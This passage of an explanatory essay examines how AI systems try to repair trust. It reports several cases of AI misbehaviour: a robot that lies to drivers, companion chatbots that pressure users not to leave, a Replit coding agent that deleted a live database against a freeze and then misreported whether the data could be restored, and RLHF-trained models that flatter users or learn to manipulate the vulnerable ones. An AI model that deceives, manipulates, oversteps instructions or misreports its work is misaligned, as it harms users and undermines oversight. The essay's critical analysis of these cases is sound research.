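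Whether a message would still work after disclosure is the easiest of the four to test, and two small experiments in that review had different results. In one, 24 students played a whack-a-mole game in which a robot secretly shared out the wins by misreporting who had been fastest. When the students learned this, they were just as willing to play again. In the other, a robot made a mistake and blamed its human partner. The 14 adults who partnered with it then entrusted it with fewer tokens in a money game. The students had lost nothing that mattered to them, whereas the partners knew they were being blamed for the robot's error.

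Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on a repair message. An experimenter could show some users an apology and others the same apology with an added line: "We send this after every complaint because it brings customers back." If trust recovered only in the first group, the apology had worked only because people didn't know its purpose. A company could add a similar line to a notice it sends only after its product passes a test, and lose very little trust.

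### An apology that left out the lie

Most experiments on trust repair begin with a mistake. In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Rogers, Webber and Howard began with a deliberate lie. Participants drove a simulated car to a hospital with a friend who would die if they took too long. The car's robotic assistant told them that it had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. When they arrived, they learned that there had been no police, and the assistant gave one of five replies:

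- It announced only that they had arrived.
- It said "I am sorry" and nothing else.
- It said it was sorry that it had deceived them.
- It said so more emotionally, and asked for forgiveness.
- It apologized and explained that it had expected them to drive recklessly because they were upset, and had judged that a lie was the best way to slow them down.

Esposito and colleagues report that 45 per cent of the 20 in-person participants and 31 per cent of the 341 online participants followed the robot's advice. Trust fell after every reply, so no message repaired it.

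Accounts disagree about which reply worked best. Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, announced that a simple "I am sorry" repaired trust better than the other four. Esposito and colleagues write that it left trust significantly lower than the others did. In their summary table, however, "lower" refers to the change in trust, and a smaller change would mean a smaller loss, which agrees with Georgia Tech.

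The review also seems to reverse another result from the same experiment. It reports that only 11 per cent of drivers without a robot exceeded the speed limit, which would mean that the robot's warning about police made people speed far more. The figure makes sense only as the share who kept to the limit. In that case, the robot multiplied the odds of obeying the limit by about 3.6, close to the factor of 3.5 that Georgia Tech announced. Georgia Tech's version of the apology result is therefore more likely to be right, though the two accounts alone aren't enough to be certain.

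If it is right, the least informative apology preserved the most trust. Rogers attributes this to people assuming that a robot's false statement is a malfunction, which "I am sorry" does not correct. The reply with no apology didn't correct it either, so the regret must also have helped. Georgia Tech reports that explaining the lie worked best among people whom the robot told about it.

The explanation was also the most useful reply. A driver who heard it knows that the robot may invent hazards when it thinks she is upset, so she can discount its warnings at those times and believe them otherwise. A driver who heard only "I am sorry" will probably assume a sensor was faulty, and may rely on the robot's next warning for the wrong reason. Nothing in "I am sorry" is false, but it would be unlikely to restore trust if drivers were also told that the robot had lied on purpose and that people trust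 it more when it doesn't mention this.

The robot was meant to make people drive more safely, and participants rated their trust in it without having to drive with it again. Still, the experiment is the closest that trust repair research has come to testing manipulation directly, because the robot's five replies differed in how much of the truth they gave.

### Messages that keep people from leaving

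Companion apps simulate conversation with a friend or partner, and their makers have a commercial interest in keeping users talking. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) summarizes research by Julian De Freitas and his co-authors on how the apps reply when a user says goodbye.

The researchers had a language model play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a character in an app and then wrote something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and coders checked them for emotional pressure. Some characters protested that the user was leaving too soon, claimed that they would suffer, or hinted at a secret that the user would miss. Others wrote as if the user needed permission to go.

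The researchers report such pressure in 37 per cent of 1,200 farewells, but that percentage leaves out one of the six apps. The other five produced all 374 manipulative replies in 1,000 farewells, with rates from 14 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, so the share across all six is 31 per cent, and apps can evidently do the same job without this sort of pressure.

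To see whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply was either neutral or taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same exchanges, though the neutral reply was slightly different, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

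| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people talking. The researchers traced the extra messages to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations they read, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and many users were just being polite.

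Hinting at one more thing is the most troubling tactic, since it held people longest and didn't detectably raise their intention to quit, so a company could use it without losing customers. But curiosity is less likely to hold people who sense a manipulative intention, which the HBS AI Institute calls a "cognitive defense". The tactic therefore works less well on people who see its purpose, as one would expect on the hidden-influence account of manipulation.

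All of this evidence concerns retention. Jessie had made no mistake, nobody had lost trust in her, and no reply was meant to restore it. A designer could add the same pleading or hook to an apology, but the experiments don't show what effect that would have. The best field evidence on repair by a company is still the Uber trial, which tested emails and coupons rather than messages from a machine, and measured spending.

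The farewells do show that message counts can be misleading. Someone who writes "You can't stop me" to a chatbot has sent another message, and a company that counts messages will record more engagement. Angry corrections after a failure would raise the same count, so a company that judged its apologies by how much people typed afterwards could easily mistake anger for restored trust.

Joshi and colleagues cover a wider range of tactics. They reviewed published lists of dark patterns and identified 37 that could occur in chatbots, in five groups: exploitation of data, misleading information, tactics that prolong use, false emotional connection, and pressure to pay. None of the groups is specifically about what a chatbot writes after an error, but some repair messages would fit. A chatbot that writes "I've learned from this" when it can't learn from a conversation is overstating its abilities,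 and one that claims to feel awful is simulating an emotion.

The list gives examples from existing products but doesn't measure how often any pattern occurs. Its argument about intent is the most useful for trust repair. Nobody at the company writes a chatbot's individual replies the way a designer chooses where a button goes, and an emotional apology may come from training that rewarded whatever users liked. Joshi and colleagues therefore count a pattern as dark by its effect on users, whether or not anyone intended it. They add that differences between platforms point to choices by their makers, and the contrast between Flourish and PolyBuzz supports this.

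### An agent that confessed

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin published the agent's replies, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and listed the changes the company was making.

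| What the agent wrote | What was true | What Replit changed |
|---|---|---|
| It had violated an explicit instruction. | True. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. | It began work on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but can't touch the code. |
| It had "panicked" when a query returned nothing. | Nobody could check this. What made the deletion possible was that the agent could reach live data while developing. | It began separating development databases from live ones automatically. |
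| It had destroyed months of work. | Lemkin had been on the project for little more than a week. | Nothing, since there was nothing to change. |
| He could not get the data back. | False. Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked. | It made the agent search Replit's own documentation. |

The abject confession accepted more blame than most of the scripted apologies in the experiments, but it was an unreliable account of what had happened. The mistaken claim about the data could have done the most damage, because a user who believed it would have started rebuilding records that he could have restored within minutes. An agent that has just admitted to a catastrophe may seem to have no reason to lie about the details, so its honesty about the freeze could have made its mistake about the backup more believable.

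"I panicked" is the sort of reason a person gives. In an experiment with 1,565 participants that Esposito and colleagues review, people blamed a robot less when it justified its behaviour by what it wanted. Such a reason may make users more forgiving without giving them anything to check. Masad's explanation was plainer and more useful because Lemkin could test it. He could ask the agent to delete a dummy table to see whether it could still reach the live data.

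The confession didn't predict better behaviour either. Lemkin reported that the agent broke the freeze again afterwards. Like a chatbot's promise, the admission changed the text of a conversation but not the agent's permissions. Lemkin concluded that such tools had no way to enforce a freeze.

The confession is hard to call manipulative, because nobody at Replit appears to have designed it to bring Lemkin back, and it seems to have made him angrier. He responded much more warmly to Masad, who called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. But Masad's message appeared while Replit was still rolling out some of the changes and only planning others. Anyone who trusted Replit more after reading it was relying on a promise, though a specific one from a person who could keep it. This is also a single case, and the public knows about it mostly from Lemkin's own posts.

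### What the law forbids

Four sets of rules could apply to a message that brings people back to a faulty system. None mentions apologies, and legislators did not have trust repair in mind when they wrote them.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company need not have intended the harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

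The condition about a different decision resembles the comparison with a control group in an experiment, because a regulator would need to know what users do without the message. Questionnaires about trust don't measure that. The simulated evacuation does provide this kind of evidence, since a promise made at the moment of decision greatly raised the share of people who followed a robot that had led them on a detour.

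A company could still argue that its apology did not impair users' ability to decide. In the worked example of the classifier, the apology made the user more willing to accept any answer but barely changed how well she could tell right answers from wrong ones. A court would have to settle whether greater willingness alone impairs an informed decision.

Harm is the bigger obstacle to applying the Article. A user who accepts five more wrong animal labels in a hundred has not suffered significant harm. A nurse who starts using a system again after it misreads drug doses might harm a patient, and the Article also covers harm to other people. So the same apology could be lawful in one product and prohibited in another.

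Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design or run interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely. It doesn't require significant harm, but its scope is narrow in other ways. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores material from its users and spreads it to the public, as a social network does. A chatbot that answers one customer in private usually does neither, although a chatbot inside a social network may be part of that network's interface. The Article also exempts most small companies and any practice already covered by the EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices.

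That directive is probably the more practical rule for consumers in Europe. It prohibits false or deceptive information that is likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision she would not otherwise have made, including a decision to keep a product. It doesn't protect Lemkin, who was acting as a business.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The Commission treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The Commission counts a small harm to many people as substantial, so its test suits a faulty product with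 a million users better than the AI Act's test does.

The Commission has used these powers against companies that made untested claims about AI. In 2025 it finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a lawyer's. The company had to pay $193,000. Like that advertisement, an update notice makes a claim about how well a system works.

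Retention tactics have drawn larger penalties. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard for them to cancel. That month the Commission also ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from their use. Joshi and colleagues point out that the legal concept of a dark pattern centres on getting people to give up something of value, such as money or data, while designers also worry about harms that build up slowly. The legal concept may not cover a few extra minutes with Jessie or a user's misplaced confidence in a classifier.

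### Whether an empty apology breaks these rules

If the classifier's company has fixed nothing, it could still tell users "I'm so sorry, I'll do better" or "We have updated the model to fix this."

| Rule | "I'm so sorry, I'll do better" | "We have updated the model to fix this" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Very unlikely to break it unless renewed use is dangerous | Deceptive, but lawful under this Article unless significant harm is likely |
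| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Probably outside it, unless the classifier is part of an online platform | The same, and the directive on unfair practices would take precedence for consumers |
| EU directive on unfair practices | Hard to show that it misinformed anyone | Probably breaks it if users keep paying as a result |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Hard to call deceptive unless users reasonably took it to mean a repair was under way | Probably breaks it |

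No regulator is known to have brought a case over either sort of message, so these are inferences from the wording of the rules.

The pattern in the table gives companies a bad incentive. The vaguer message carries almost no legal risk, and users can't check it. The refund message that suited Alice best specified the cause, the money and the date, and any of those details could become evidence against the company if it were false. A cautious lawyer might therefore remove the details that would let users judge whether to come back.

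American advertising law could provide a partial remedy. The Federal Trade Commission requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it, so a company that announces a repair should already have test results to support it. Enforcing this rule for update notices would make false notices riskier, but it would not affect apologies that make no objective claim. A regulator could require those apologies to state whether the company has changed the system since the failure, so that users would know this when deciding whether to trust it again.

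## How models trained on user approval learn to repair trust

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of their replies, so if people like a certain kind of apology, training can make it more common. A company can therefore end up with a chatbot that is good at regaining users' trust, even if nobody there wrote its apologies or intended this result. But people are judging the reply itself, and they usually can't tell whether the chatbot will make fewer mistakes in the future.

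### From a rating to a habit

Suppose a chatbot invents one in five of its citations, and a student objects to an invented one. It might send a soothing reply: "I'm so sorry, you're absolutely right. Here is a better source." Or it might send an accurate one: "I can't check whether papers exist, and I invent about one citation in five. Please look this one up before you use it." Both replies include a second citation, with the same chance of being invented. The student then clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a paid rater compares the two replies and picks one.

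Developers commonly train on such judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model on many comparisons between replies, so that it can score each reply by predicting how much people will prefer it. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often, while limiting how far it drifts from its earlier behaviour.

Reward models often use the Bradley–Terry formula, which ties scores to choices:

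score of A − score of B = ln(times people prefer A ÷ times people prefer B)

If people pick the soothing reply 60 times in 100, its score is higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does with such a gap. In the ideal case,

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × *e*^(β × score)

where β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores. In the example, training multiplies the odds of the soothing reply by 1.5 to the power β. A chatbot that began by sending each reply half the time will send the soothing one 60 per cent of the time if β is 1, 88 per cent if β is 5 and 98 per cent if β is 10. A mild preference among raters has become a habit. The chatbot still invents one citation in five, because the scores never depended on that.

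If raters prefer the accurate reply, the same arithmetic makes that reply more common. The effect of training also depends on how often the model already gives a reply. If the chatbot originally sent the soothing reply only once in 100 times, a β of 5 raises that to about 7 per cent. Shapira and colleagues similarly note that a model that keeps to its answer whatever the user believes produces hardly any agreeing replies for training to strengthen. They also show that average scores can mislead when β is large, because a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones.

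### Apologies for right answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of accuracy, and one form of it looks just like trust repair. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta questions, then challenged their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In their example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When challenged, it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers even after saying they were highly confident.

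Even if Claude 1.3 also apologised after every wrong answer, an apology would be only 1.02 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one, so it would be almost no evidence of an error. A user who believed an apology for a correct answer would lose trust in that answer and might come to trust a wrong replacement.

These were finished products, so their behaviour alone doesn't show that human ratings caused it. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply was chosen. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. When the researchers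 optimised replies against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

### How strongly raters prefer agreement

Early studies of preference data did not always separate sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92 per cent of 299 test items. They applied it to HH-RLHF, to votes by members of the public on the website Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, which collects judgments from annotators in five countries.

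| Dataset | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. Results for the harmful cases also varied by dataset. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment.

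A preference for agreement that looks negligible in the data could still become conspicuous in a trained model. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can make their scores differ, so ties don't weaken the effect. With ties excluded from the table, the more agreeable reply won 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60 per cent in the example with the student, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. The comparison with that example is rough, because many of these users were right and "more agreeable" covers differences of degree.

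Shapira and colleagues also tested reward models directly. For each factual question on which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The share was slightly higher when the user had challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?", which is the situation closest to trust repair.

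The researchers then generated several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more sycophantic where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic where it scored correction higher. Separately, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version without that training.

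Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy grows fastest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because she may hold the misconception that the prompt contains. This is especially likely after a complaint. A user who wrongly tells a chatbot that it has made a mistake, and then clicks thumbs-up when it apologises, is approving a reply that accepts her error.

### When users do the rating

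Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to get good ratings through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

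This makes the behaviour hard to catch. A company that reads 100 random conversations would expect to find two with vulnerable users, but would have a 13 per cent chance of finding none. If repair messages work the same way, a chatbot could learn to grovel only to people who respond to grovelling, while its average apology looked reasonable. However, the users in this experiment were programs, and the researchers chose how easily they could be manipulated.

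OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the replies had become overly supportive but disingenuous.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

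OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. The user trial measured thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Measuring approval is a poor way to check a model that training has pushed too far towards winning approval, because that fault raises the score.

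The company promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give testers' judgment more weight, offer some users an optional early trial, and list known limitations in release notes.

These accounts are themselves attempts at trust repair, and fairly good ones by the standards that suit users. The company names causes, reports a repair and makes promises specific enough that someone could catch it breaking them. Users could tell for themselves whether the flattery had gone, and they can read the release notes, but they can't see whether testers' doubts now stop launches. The accounts also don't measure how much each change contributed, so they support the idea that ratings teach sycophancy but don't isolate the effect of ratings.

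OpenAI also reported cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect across 14 models. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no further training. Replacing human raters with an automated judge doesn't remove the pressure towards sycophancy either. The researchers picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, then trained a small model on a judge's scores. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

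### What models do after they apologise

None of these studies followed a model from its apology to its next action, but Ufeoshi and colleagues did in the 8,640 Prisoner's Dilemma games described earlier, which were played between copies of one model.

When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a record of an earlier round, they apologised 95 and 97 percentage points more often after exploiting the other agent than after being exploited. If training had only taught them to placate, they would have apologised regardless of who was at fault. For Claude Opus 4.8 the difference was 14 points, and Mistral Large 3 apologised 11 points more often when it was the victim. When apologies were free, Claude apologised after mutual cooperation only under payoffs that heavily penalised even mutual cooperation, so it may have been responding to a bad result for both sides.

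An apology is useful to the other agent if it predicts that the apologiser will cooperate. For cases where an agent sometimes apologised and sometimes didn't, the table gives the share of games in which it cooperated next.

| Agent and previous round | After apologising | Without apologising |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, had exploited the other | 73% | 41% |
| Claude, both had defected | 79% | 51% |
| Claude, other had exploited it | 48% | 68% |
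| Mistral, both had defected | 49% | 94% |

An apology from Claude after it had defected was a reason to trust it more, but an apology from Mistral after both agents had defected was a reason to trust it less. An apology alone therefore doesn't show whether to trust an agent more or less. In the 30 games where one copy of Mistral had cooperated and the other had defected, with no earlier history, both copies apologised and then defected. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after exploiting the other agent, and then cooperated 96 and 99 per cent of the time respectively.

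In the experiment that allowed compensation, GPT-5.5 gave it in 29 of 30 games after exploiting the other agent, and Gemini did so in 8 of 30. Mutual cooperation followed in all of these games. Gemini also cooperated in the 22 games where it apologised without giving compensation, but the other copy of Gemini defected in 18 of them. Compensation may therefore have persuaded the recipient without giving it new information about Gemini. For Claude, mutual cooperation followed 3 of 14 apologies with compensation and 9 of 16 without it. Mistral gave compensation in all 30 games, and mutual cooperation followed once.

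The agents chose whether to apologise and pay, so these results are associations, and the apology may not have affected what came next. Some mismatches between words and actions may also be confusion, since Claude sometimes proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection, and then chose it. No human user took part, which matters more for trust repair, because a copy of the same model doesn't click thumbs-up, get annoyed or leave for a competitor. The researchers also tested finished models, so the results don't show which part of training produced the differences.

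### How much of the evidence concerns repair

The studies here show that raters somewhat favour agreement, that reward models often pass this preference on, and that training on users' ratings can teach manipulation. It is reasonable to infer from these findings that chatbots learn to soothe users after errors, but none of the studies tests this directly. To show that a model learns repair messages from approval, a researcher would train one copy of it on ratings that people give straight after an apology, train another copy without those ratings, and compare how the two apologise and how often they err afterwards.

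The closest evidence on ratings is the study by Ashktorab and colleagues described earlier, in which people chose between chatbot apologies. They ranked the wordings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is also used to fit reward models, so a reward model fitted to their 1,326 choices would also favour explanatory apologies overall. Training on its scores would teach a chatbot to give a cause for its errors, but raters who can't check the cause would reward a plausible invention as readily as the truth. Some people who chose the explanation said they did so because the chatbot seemed able to correct itself, although they had read only a script.

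Nobody trained a model on those choices, and chatbots may have learned to apologise elsewhere. The human writing they first learn from is full of apologies. Before reinforcement learning, developers also train them on example answers, and a polite writer of those answers will apologise when someone complains. Comparing the same chatbot before and after RLHF would help to separate these sources. Shapira and colleagues made that comparison for agreement with mistaken users, but didn't count apologies.

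### Remedies

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes models that rejected obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but accepted them when the user claimed to agree with them. Training on artificial examples, an early approach to this problem, made the models less sycophantic.

Other remedies change the reward. Sharma and colleagues prompted Claude 2's preference model with a dialogue in which a person asked for truthful answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies then gave more truthful answers than choosing with the ordinary preference model. According to Shapira and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a penalty for agreement from the reward, which also reduced sycophancy when they chose the highest-scoring of several replies.

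Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was. If the student's complaint had been mistaken, and a reply that gave in to it had scored 0.41 higher than the reply that corrected her, the penalty would be 0.41. They haven't trained a model with this penalty, and applying it requires software that can detect both when a reply agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. This is a serious difficulty for apologies, because penalising every "you're right, I'm sorry" would also make a chatbot less likely to admit real errors.

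Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest intervening earlier, by recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't favour agreement in cases that call for correction. Their comparison of datasets makes this plausible, but they don't test it. Ufeoshi and colleagues describe a more direct design by Harland and colleagues, Act-Assess-Apologise, in which an agent identifies its undesirable behaviour, apologises and then adapts.

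Rewarding later outcomes is the remedy that best fits the original problem. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", though it reports no result in either of its accounts. The weight needed depends on how often users discover errors.

Suppose students give the soothing reply a thumbs-up 60 per cent of the time and the accurate one 40 per cent. Students who read the soothing reply use the second citation unchecked, and 20 in 100 of them end up relying on an invented paper. Those who read the accurate reply look the paper up, and none of them rely on an invented one. A week later the company asks everyone whether the citation was sound. If misled students always find out, 80 per cent of the first group and 100 per cent of the second are satisfied, and the accurate reply gets more reward if the later answer counts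 for more than half of the total reward. If only a quarter of the misled students find out, 95 per cent of the first group are satisfied, and the later answer has to count for more than 80 per cent.

The developer could avoid the problem with citations by looking up each paper automatically and rewarding the chatbot only for real ones. No such check exists for marriage advice, so the developer would have to ask users, some of whom will never learn that the advice was bad.
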